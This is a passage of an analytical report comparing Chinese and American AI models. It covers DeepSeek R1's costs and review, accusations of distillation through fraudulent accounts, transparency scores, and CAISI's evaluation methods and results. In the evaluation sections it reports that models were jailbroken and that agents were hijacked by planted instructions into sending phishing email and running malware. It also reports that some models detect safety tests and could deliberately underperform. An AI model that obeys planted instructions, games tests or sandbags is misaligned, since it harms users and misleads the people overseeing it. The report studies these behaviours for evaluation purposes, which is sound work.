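According to Scientific American, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to tone down language that made the model sound human and to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. The change in language matters because a passage where a model appears to catch its own mistake strongly impresses readers. DeepSeek says in the paper that it trained R1 on first-person reasoning because users find it more engaging, and warns that the style may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

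The version that DeepSeek posted in January contained no cost figure, CTV News noted. The later one has a breakdown:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The first line is easy to check, because DeepSeek says it used 512 chips for about 198 hours, and 512 × 198 is 101,376. As with V3, the total leaves out preparatory work, here experiments with a smaller model on other chips. It also leaves out training the base model, so the $294,000 that headlines gave as the cost of R1 covers only the last stage.

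To try to keep test questions out of the training data, DeepSeek also reported deleting any text that shared a run of ten words or word-pieces with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admits that the filter misses paraphrases and that contamination may have raised scores on tests published before 2024.

The full results only partly support the claim that R1 matched OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME against o1's 79.2. It scored lower than o1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7), and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores. As with Manus, each company had tested its own product. DeepSeek also states that R1 could not use tools such as a search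 engine and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. The paper is worth reading for such admissions, which few launch posts include.

Peer review doesn't remove the need to check a paper's figures. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, which it describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the mathematics, coding, science and logic sets listed in the paper hold fewer than 90,000. R1-Zero may have used a larger collection than the one listed. The mismatch casts little doubt on the results, but a reviewer should ask the company about it.

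The review made outside scientists more confident in the method. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, one commentator said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". But the company did not publish its training data with the paper, so readers have to rely on what DeepSeek told the referees about where R1's ability came from.

### Repeating the method

Other groups began trying to reproduce R1 within weeks of its release. *DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail for a serious attempt but not for an exact copy. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, found that the best design for the learning algorithm and rewards was still largely unexplored, and compared the projects' settings and results to work out possible good practices.

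*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several attempts to replicate R1 and R1-Zero. Open-R1, run by the AI company Hugging Face, set out to rebuild the whole R1 process in public and reported results competitive with R1's. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried the R1-Zero method on small models, and TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, tried to do the same at the lowest possible cost. Another group scored 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model, which was the best score at the time for an open replication of R1-Zero.

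That is well short of R1-Zero's 77.9 percent, but the model has about a hundredth of V3's parameters. The result supports the claim that this kind of training works outside DeepSeek. Confirming that DeepSeek reached its own score in the way it described, or for the price it gave, would require repeating the run at full size.

Small replications have become very cheap. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the same general kind of training on a single rented chip. The pilot cost $3.25 and the full run $5.44, and the code, settings, logs and all 8,124 answers used in the evaluation are public. A ministry with one competent engineer could do the same, so cost is no longer a good reason to accept a published method without testing it.

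Replications also help assess the suspicion that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. If other teams get strong reasoning from trial and error alone, DeepSeek had less need to copy. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for Nature, told the magazine that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that, judging by the replications, the method was probably good enough without them.

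The argument is reasonable, but it has two gaps. First, only replications of the R1-Zero type support it, because Open-R1's first stage trains a model on reasoning that R1 produced. Second, every replication starts from a base model already trained on much of the web. DeepSeek says that V3's base model was trained on a large amount of worked reasoning before the trial-and-error stage began, and some of that reasoning may have come from OpenAI's models through web pages. The replications show that deliberate copying isn't needed to explain R1, but they can't rule it out.

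### The distillation dispute

Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". However, it is fairly specific to reasoning examples and OpenAI, and does not cover other American developers.

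The accusations became much more detailed in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. More followed in June and September:

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | When Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|
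| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million (May to July) | September |

The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by SCSP, a Washington think tank. The September figure comes from ThePrint. The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba figures can't simply be added together.

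Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step or to grade answers, both of which are useful for training another model.

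In September the American agencies issued an advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). They said the models these companies had copied included OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, as well as Claude. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

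The evidence that large-scale extraction took place is strong, in part because Anthropic described the traffic in detail. But outsiders can't check the counts without the account records. SCSP, which takes the threat seriously, calls the counts allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells competing models and supports export controls. It argues in the same post that distillation explains why Chinese laboratories seem to progress despite the controls.

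The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1 and V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough to have been used for the originals. DeepSeek released updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the advisory may refer to those. If so, much of the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million, which was the cost of the December 2024 model.

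The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the copying transferred, but DeepSeek's own work gives some sense of scale. It trained its six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and says they reasoned better than the standard versions of the models it started from. By that measure, 13 million exchanges could matter a great deal, even though they contain very little text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training run. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek look more like a supplement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

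China's Commerce Ministry called the U.S. accusations about distillation groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. State media took the same line, including Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the Global Times. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance but had not read the reports, according to the Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

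The main complaint concerns fraudulent accounts and proxy services used to get around a ban on access from China, which the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address. The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, as Anthropic and the American agencies also say, and Chinese developers do publish weights that foreigners may learn from. To settle the complaint, an auditor accepted by both sides would have to examine the account records and the training data, and neither side seems likely to agree to that.

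How much Chinese laboratories depend on American outputs doesn't change what their models can do today, but it affects forecasts. If they depend heavily on these outputs, their progress should slow when American companies block them or keep their best models private, and they should find it hard to take the lead. If the outputs are only a shortcut, blocking access would delay the laboratories and cost them some money but wouldn't stop them. Even a laboratory that depends on a stronger model could surpass it, because it can use that model to write exercises and grade answers, and then let its own model improve by trial and error.

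One could test this by watching whether the accused laboratories fall behind after American companies cut them off. So far the cut-off hasn't been effective enough for a clean test. Anthropic attributed about nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba alone in the summer of 2026 as it had to all three laboratories in February, though some of the increase may come from better detection. For now, a forecaster should probably make two projections, one with continued access to American models and one without.

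### What papers leave out

Most developers publish less than DeepSeek did about V3 and R1. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about how they build, test and distribute their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although several of its criteria were stricter. It was the first edition to include Chinese companies.

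| Developer | Model | Score out of 100 | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team |

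Most of the scores come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. The last column matters because companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. OpenAI prepared its own report but DeepSeek did not, so the three-point gap between them is very weak evidence of a difference in transparency.

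DeepSeek scored low despite publishing so much detail about its training because the index also covers where the data came from, how people use the model and what effects it has, and publishing weights earns few points in those areas. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Across the industry, companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Outsiders would need that information to settle arguments about cost, copying and uptake. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so any score that a developer publishes may be affected by contamination.

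The compute check, however, is harder to apply to the American laboratories than to DeepSeek. Stanford CRFM reports that Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. An analyst in Beijing who wanted to test a claim about what o3 cost to train would therefore lack the model size that the formula requires.

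## Tests run by outside evaluators

CAISI, the American government's testing body, has published its own tests of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. It has described its method in enough detail for outsiders to see where the method could go wrong.

### How CAISI tests an open-weight model

CAISI downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and runs them on cloud servers that it controls. It avoids the developer's own online service, which may include filters that the downloaded model lacks. Tests through such a service could give different results, especially on security, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Private servers also keep the test questions from the developer. CAISI can't download closed American models, so it sends them its questions through commercial cloud services.

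Next, CAISI copies the settings the developer recommends. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and how long the model may think before answering, which CAISI sets to the maximum. With GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, CAISI also had to choose between 16-bit weights and a more compact 8-bit version. It chose the 8-bit version because Zhipu seems to serve that one to users.

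CAISI reruns a test that the developer has already reported and looks for the same score, to catch mistakes in the set-up. To evaluate DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used GPQA-Diamond, the best-validated questions in the GPQA science test. For GLM-5.2 it also used a mathematics competition. Matching scores are reassuring, but both tests consist of single questions with short answers, so they could miss a fault that appears only when the model works as an agent, such as a garbled command after fifty steps.

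CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. Without such a commitment, an evaluator could run thirty tests, publish nine and get almost any ranking it liked. But the set changes between reports. The GLM-5.2 report left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. Outsiders can't check that CAISI didn't choose such changes to shape the results unless it publishes its list beforehand.

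Several of the tests require the model to act as an agent, and agents usually do better with more time. CAISI therefore runs the models in a standard, simple scaffold and, on most of these tests, limits how many "weighted tokens" they can use. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each new token it reads adds 23 percent of a token, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds 2 percent. The 2 percent adds up because an agent rereads the record of its work at each step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and reads 10 million in total, counting repeats, would use 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens. That is just under the 500,000 CAISI allows on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix reported bugs in real software.

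Bad elicitation makes a score too low, but a score can also be too high if the model saw the test material in training, which is called contamination. SWE-Bench Verified is an obvious candidate for this, since its 489 problems come from 12 popular open-source projects and the human programmers' fixes are on the web. CAISI can't search a developer's training data to check whether it includes them.

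CAISI adds held-out tests, whose tasks the public can't see. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a small software tool in a different programming language. CAISI then runs hidden checks on the new version, and the score is the percentage of checks it passes. A score of 44 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model finished 44 percent of the tools. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which calls the set that CAISI used "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

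CAISI also gives error bars, which show how much of a score could be luck in the choice of questions. For a test with *n* questions and a score of *p*, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent on 489 questions from SWE-Bench Verified, so its standard error is √(0.753 × 0.247 ÷ 489), or about 2 percentage points, the margin CAISI reports. Its underlying success rate is probably within two standard errors of the score, between about 71 and 79 percent. Two models with margins of this size need to score about six points apart before luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But error bars don't account for contamination, a bad prompt or an odd selection of tests, any of which can matter more.

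### What the evaluations found

| Published | Chinese models | Performance tests | CAISI's overall finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 13 (of 19 in all) | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months older |
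| July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 9 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older |

The September 2025 evaluation compared the DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. No American government agency had published a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek before, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), and a Republican congressman hoped the evaluation would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2, that same week, so the evaluation was already slightly out of date.

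The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. In a table CAISI published that December, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2 and V3.1 scored 89.0.

The differences in security were much larger. Testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

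Kimi K2 Thinking beat every American model in the comparison on one mathematics test, scoring 93.1 percent to GPT-5's 91.8, but solved only 40 percent of Cybench. In its summary, CAISI described the model's progress over V3.1 as modest, especially in cyber and mathematics. The table shows slightly more progress in cyber than this suggests, because the model gained nothing on Cybench but 14 points on CVE-Bench, the other cyber test.

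CAISI also asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, and its answers in English agreed with about 7 percent. An evaluator who tested only in English would have judged it relatively uncensored.

GLM-5.2 had the most mixed results. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and rated its cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked against it. It refused most of 30 requests with a plainly criminal purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks without a stated criminal purpose. Refusals also have limited value in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing.

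CAISI's figures don't support Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent to GLM-5.2's 75 on SWE-Bench Verified, and 61 to 42 on PortBench.

### DeepSeek V4 as a consistency check

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI concluded from DeepSeek's published scores that the model should be about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro was only about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

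DeepSeek claimed less than its scores suggested. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company wrote in its technical paper that the model was "3 to 6 months behind" the best ones. Horowitz notes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the company also said V4 Pro fell short of GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's estimate differed from the evaluator's by two to five months, and ChinaTalk's writers thought the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted.

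These are CAISI's scores, in percent, with the tests on which V4 came closest to GPT-5.5 at the top:

| Test | Kind of task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
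| GPQA-Diamond | Science, multiple choice | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting software | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six tests and at least 33 points behind on the other three. Chance can't explain this pattern, since the PortBench gap is nearly six times its standard error.

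V4 did badly on both of the tests whose tasks are private, but also on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Contamination, meaning that DeepSeek trained on the public tests deliberately or by accident, could explain the low scores on the private tests but would not easily explain the low score on CTF-Archive-Diamond. That score is somewhat uncertain, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the results for the rest. However, there was a similar gap when GLM-5.2 later took the full test and scored 39 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

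GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model, scored 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench, almost the same drop as V4's from 74 to 44. Opus 4.8 fell from 87 to 61. A large drop between these two tests is therefore normal for any model below the very top and isn't a sign that a developer cheated. Both American models may also have seen the public bugs, but then contamination would have inflated all three models' scores, not only DeepSeek's.

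V4 matched or slightly beat GPT-5.4 mini on every test given to both. Its results look quite steady compared with those of a model at its own level, though they look erratic compared with GPT-5.5's.

Six of the tests hardly separate V4 from GPT-5.5. On the mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, every model in the table scores 87 percent or more, which leaves the better ones little room to pull ahead. This doesn't apply to FrontierScience, where V4 was still only five points behind. The reason there may be that FrontierScience asks for short answers, as the mathematics tests do, whereas porting a tool or breaking into a system takes many steps, and one bad step can ruin the rest. Lambert (2026) argues more generally, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that describing the gap as a single distance hides which abilities each group of models has.

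DeepSeek's choice of tests also contributed, since it reported none of the three on which V4 trailed badly.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. V4 may have needed a larger token budget or a different scaffold than CAISI gave it. The held-out tests were also a little less secret from the American companies, because CAISI accessed their models through cloud services. There is no evidence that anyone took advantage of this, but doing so could have helped the American models.

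An evaluator could separate these explanations with a few more runs. Bugs that programmers reported and fixed only after V4's release would test the same skill as SWE-Bench Verified with no chance of contamination. If V4 did much worse on them than on the SWE-Bench Verified bugs, and GPT-5.5 didn't, DeepSeek's public score would look inflated. Doubling the PortBench budget would show whether V4 was running out of tokens. Until someone runs these tests, the simplest reading is that V4 was roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini at everything CAISI measured, and that the tests DeepSeek chose were poor measures of how far ahead the best American models were. Contamination may have added a few points, but the results in the table can be explained without it.

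### How much the set-up matters

For mathematics, Zhipu recommends a prompt that tells GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then its confidence in that answer. When CAISI left this prompt out, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 was only about one point behind GPT-5.5 on each of the three tests. A tester who overlooked this recommendation on the model's download page would have found a clear American lead in mathematics, with small error bars.

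An evaluator's score for the same model can change from one report to the next. In its July report, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Within a week, NIST published a score of 24 percent for the same model and test, in the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI made with UK AISI. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion, but it is larger than the standard error would suggest. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. Scores from different evaluators therefore don't belong in one ranking, even when the benchmark has the same name.

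CAISI made a more consequential choice when it ran the capability tests on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are filters that a company places around a model to block dangerous requests, and customers normally can't remove them. CAISI wanted to measure the most each model could do, and a refusal would have counted as a failure. It left in place the refusals that developers in both countries had trained into their models.

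This set-up is right for judging how far Zhipu's engineers are behind Anthropic's, but not for judging which model is more useful to a criminal today. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, but a criminal can avoid Anthropic's filters by downloading GLM-5.2 instead. CAISI tested security and safeguards separately, with the American models' filters on, so its report has evidence on both questions, but the capability scores alone address only the first.

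The most detailed criticism of CAISI's settings comes from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter about open-weight models. They point out that V4's low overall rating depends on just three tests, the last three in the table above. They also object to the simple scaffold. Developers train their models to work inside richer programming tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, so the models perform below their best in a bare loop of commands with a fixed token budget. As evidence that such tests underrate models in general, they mention that Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was ported from one programming language to another, which changed a million lines of code.

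CAISI argues that a common scaffold makes the scores comparable. If each model were tested with the scaffold that suits it best, the results would partly measure the quality of the scaffold. This is a good reason to use a common scaffold for ranking models, but a weaker one for finding out what an attacker could do, since attackers will use the best scaffold they can get.

It is also unclear which models better elicitation would help. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, believes that open-weight models are closer to the closed ones than their test scores indicate. Lambert agrees that the tests are imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead. An evaluator could find out by running each model twice, once in the common scaffold and once in the tool its developer prefers.

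Some models also detect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research laboratory's finding that the rate at which Chinese models did this rose within a few months from almost zero to nearly the American rate. In one case, V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. This is a bigger problem for tests of safeguards than for tests of skill. A model that behaves well because its reasoning identifies a likely test may behave worse in use, but detecting a test does not enable it to fix a bug beyond its ability. It could still deliberately perform badly, and a capability score would not reveal that. In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee similarly warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour and security.

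### Secret tests and an interested tester

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Eric Hartford, is the sharpest attack on the September 2025 evaluation, which it calls "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". Hartford, who makes open-weight models with the usual refusals removed, discloses that he has a stake in the matter, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He argues that private benchmarks are unscientific because nobody else can reproduce the results. This is a real drawback, because if PortBench contained a mistake that lowered Chinese models' scores, outsiders could not find it. But publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, which would defeat the test's purpose. In May 2026 CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench, which would help. It could also publish old tasks once it stops using them, or let a university that both sides trust rerun the test.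 NIST has meanwhile moved towards more secrecy. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a July programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose.

CAISI's main conclusions don't depend on the secret tests, however. GPT-5.5 also scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on two public tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench. Anyone with the money can repeat those two tests, but without the companies' help they would have to run the American models with the filters on.

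The British institute, UK AISI, offers another check. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that it ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, as in CAISI's cyber tests. V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which roughly agrees with CAISI's overall verdict that it was similar to GPT-5. The agreement is impressive, but the two institutes aren't entirely separate, since they work together and CAISI runs its agents in Inspect, software that UK AISI developed.

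In July UK AISI cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps in American models' cyber ability. By December, Moonshot's newest open-weight model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks that were better defended than those in earlier tests, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This British finding that a Chinese model matched a strong American one is useful evidence that official Western testers don't simply find what Washington would like.

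Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open-weight models, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's. CAISI didn't test Mistral or Meta's Llama, which he names, but it did test OpenAI's gpt-oss, which he himself calls very easy to jailbreak. His complaint that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias and never for American bias is better supported. CAISI's instructions, which came from the White House's AI plan, covered only Chinese bias.

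He is also right that the evaluation presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and that a model running on a user's own computer sends nothing to China. Officials are therefore wrong to cite the evaluation as proof of espionage.

CAISI's duties give it conflicting motives. NIST's page for the body under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists both evaluating adversaries' systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. The new name reflects the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. CAISI's voluntary agreements with American developers let it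 test models before release, and NIST says it renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions.

The results don't consistently favour American products, as one would expect if these pressures had distorted the scores. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Hartford had said that CAISI gave no method for the first cost finding. For V4, CAISI published the token prices, counted only tasks that both models had solved, and explained that GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in price and ability to compare. The favourable findings on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and on its closeness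 to Opus 4.6 in cyber, are also evidence against distortion.

Political influence is easier to see in what CAISI tests and in how its superiors announce the results. The Commerce Secretary announced American dominance in 2025, though some of the gaps in scores were about one point. A foreign ministry can reasonably use the tables of results, ignore the announcements and ask which tests are missing.

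The testing itself has support in both parties. Budd, the Republican senator who objected to the reported publication ban, cited the V4 evaluation in his letter. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI could not go without a leader while Chinese models were advancing so fast.

### What Chinese evaluators publish

Chinese evaluators have published less material that a foreign government could use to compare named models, because CAICT's reports omit company names. SuperCLUE's rankings are the closest Chinese counterpart to the American and British work.

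Chinese developers most often cite two other domestic benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. University researchers, not regulators, seem to have written both. They collected real Chinese exam questions from the internet on subjects such as history, literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. The C-Eval paper argues that English-language tests favour the knowledge of the countries that produce them. This is a fair complaint, because an American model that knows little about Chinese traffic law is less useful in China, and CAISI's nine tests of V4 could not have shown that.

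These benchmarks, however, are weak evidence about the frontier. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others report scores in the 80s or 90s, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. The questions are available online, so they are likely to end up in training data even if nobody intends it. One Chinese forum described C-Eval as easy to cheat on and said that companies used it for publicity while relying on their own internal tests.

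Some C-Eval questions are also political. One asks for the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy, and the answer marked correct is authorisation by the central government. CAISI's censorship tests instead count agreement with the Communist Party against a model, but CAISI reports those results separately from capability. C-Eval mixes questions on ideology with those on other school and university subjects, so a reader has to exclude the ideology questions before comparing models from different countries.

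In C-Eval's own results, however, ChatGPT scored higher on Party ideology than a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, so the political questions didn't simply reward Chinese models. A capable model can learn which answer an examiner wants, wherever its developer is based. The scores therefore measure knowledge of the syllabus more than a model's political leanings.

An official tester in Beijing would have trouble copying CAISI's method. It could download GLM-5.2 as easily as CAISI did, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be very unlikely to switch off their filters for it. Even if it got access to their models through a third country, some of the hacking tasks would end in refusals, and its scores would understate what the American models can do. The same applies to a tester in any country without an agreement with the American companies. Such testers should count refusals separately from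 failures and treat their cyber scores for American models as minimums.

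## Estimates of how many months one country is behind

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 on nine tests and found gaps ranging from zero in one mathematics competition to 39 points in hacking exercises. It estimated the overall lag at about eight months by combining the scores into one measure of ability, then finding the date when American models had been at that level. Other evaluators make different choices at both steps, and their estimates for V4 alone range from about two months to about eight.

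### From many scores to one

A plain average of percentages is a poor summary, because a handful of easy tests will make every model look alike. CAISI instead uses a form of Item Response Theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. From one set of answers, an examiner estimates both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the version it chose, the chance that model *i* succeeds at task *j* is

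p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For the V4 evaluation, these results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI keeps older tests such as Cybench in the calculation, which helps place models from different years on one scale.

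Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its results so that 400 points means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so they are 460 points apart and the factor is 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, which is a 93 percent chance. On easier and harder tasks the same 460 points look very different:

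| V4's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

These chances are for single tasks. Most tests mix easy and hard tasks, which narrows the gap in overall scores. Suppose V4 has a 95 percent chance on a third of the tasks, 50 percent on another third and 5 percent on the rest, for a score of 50 percent. GPT-5.5's chances would be 99.6, 93 and 43 percent, for a score of 79 percent. The actual scores were close to this on ARC-AGI-2 (46 for V4 and 79 for GPT-5.5) and PortBench (44 and 78).

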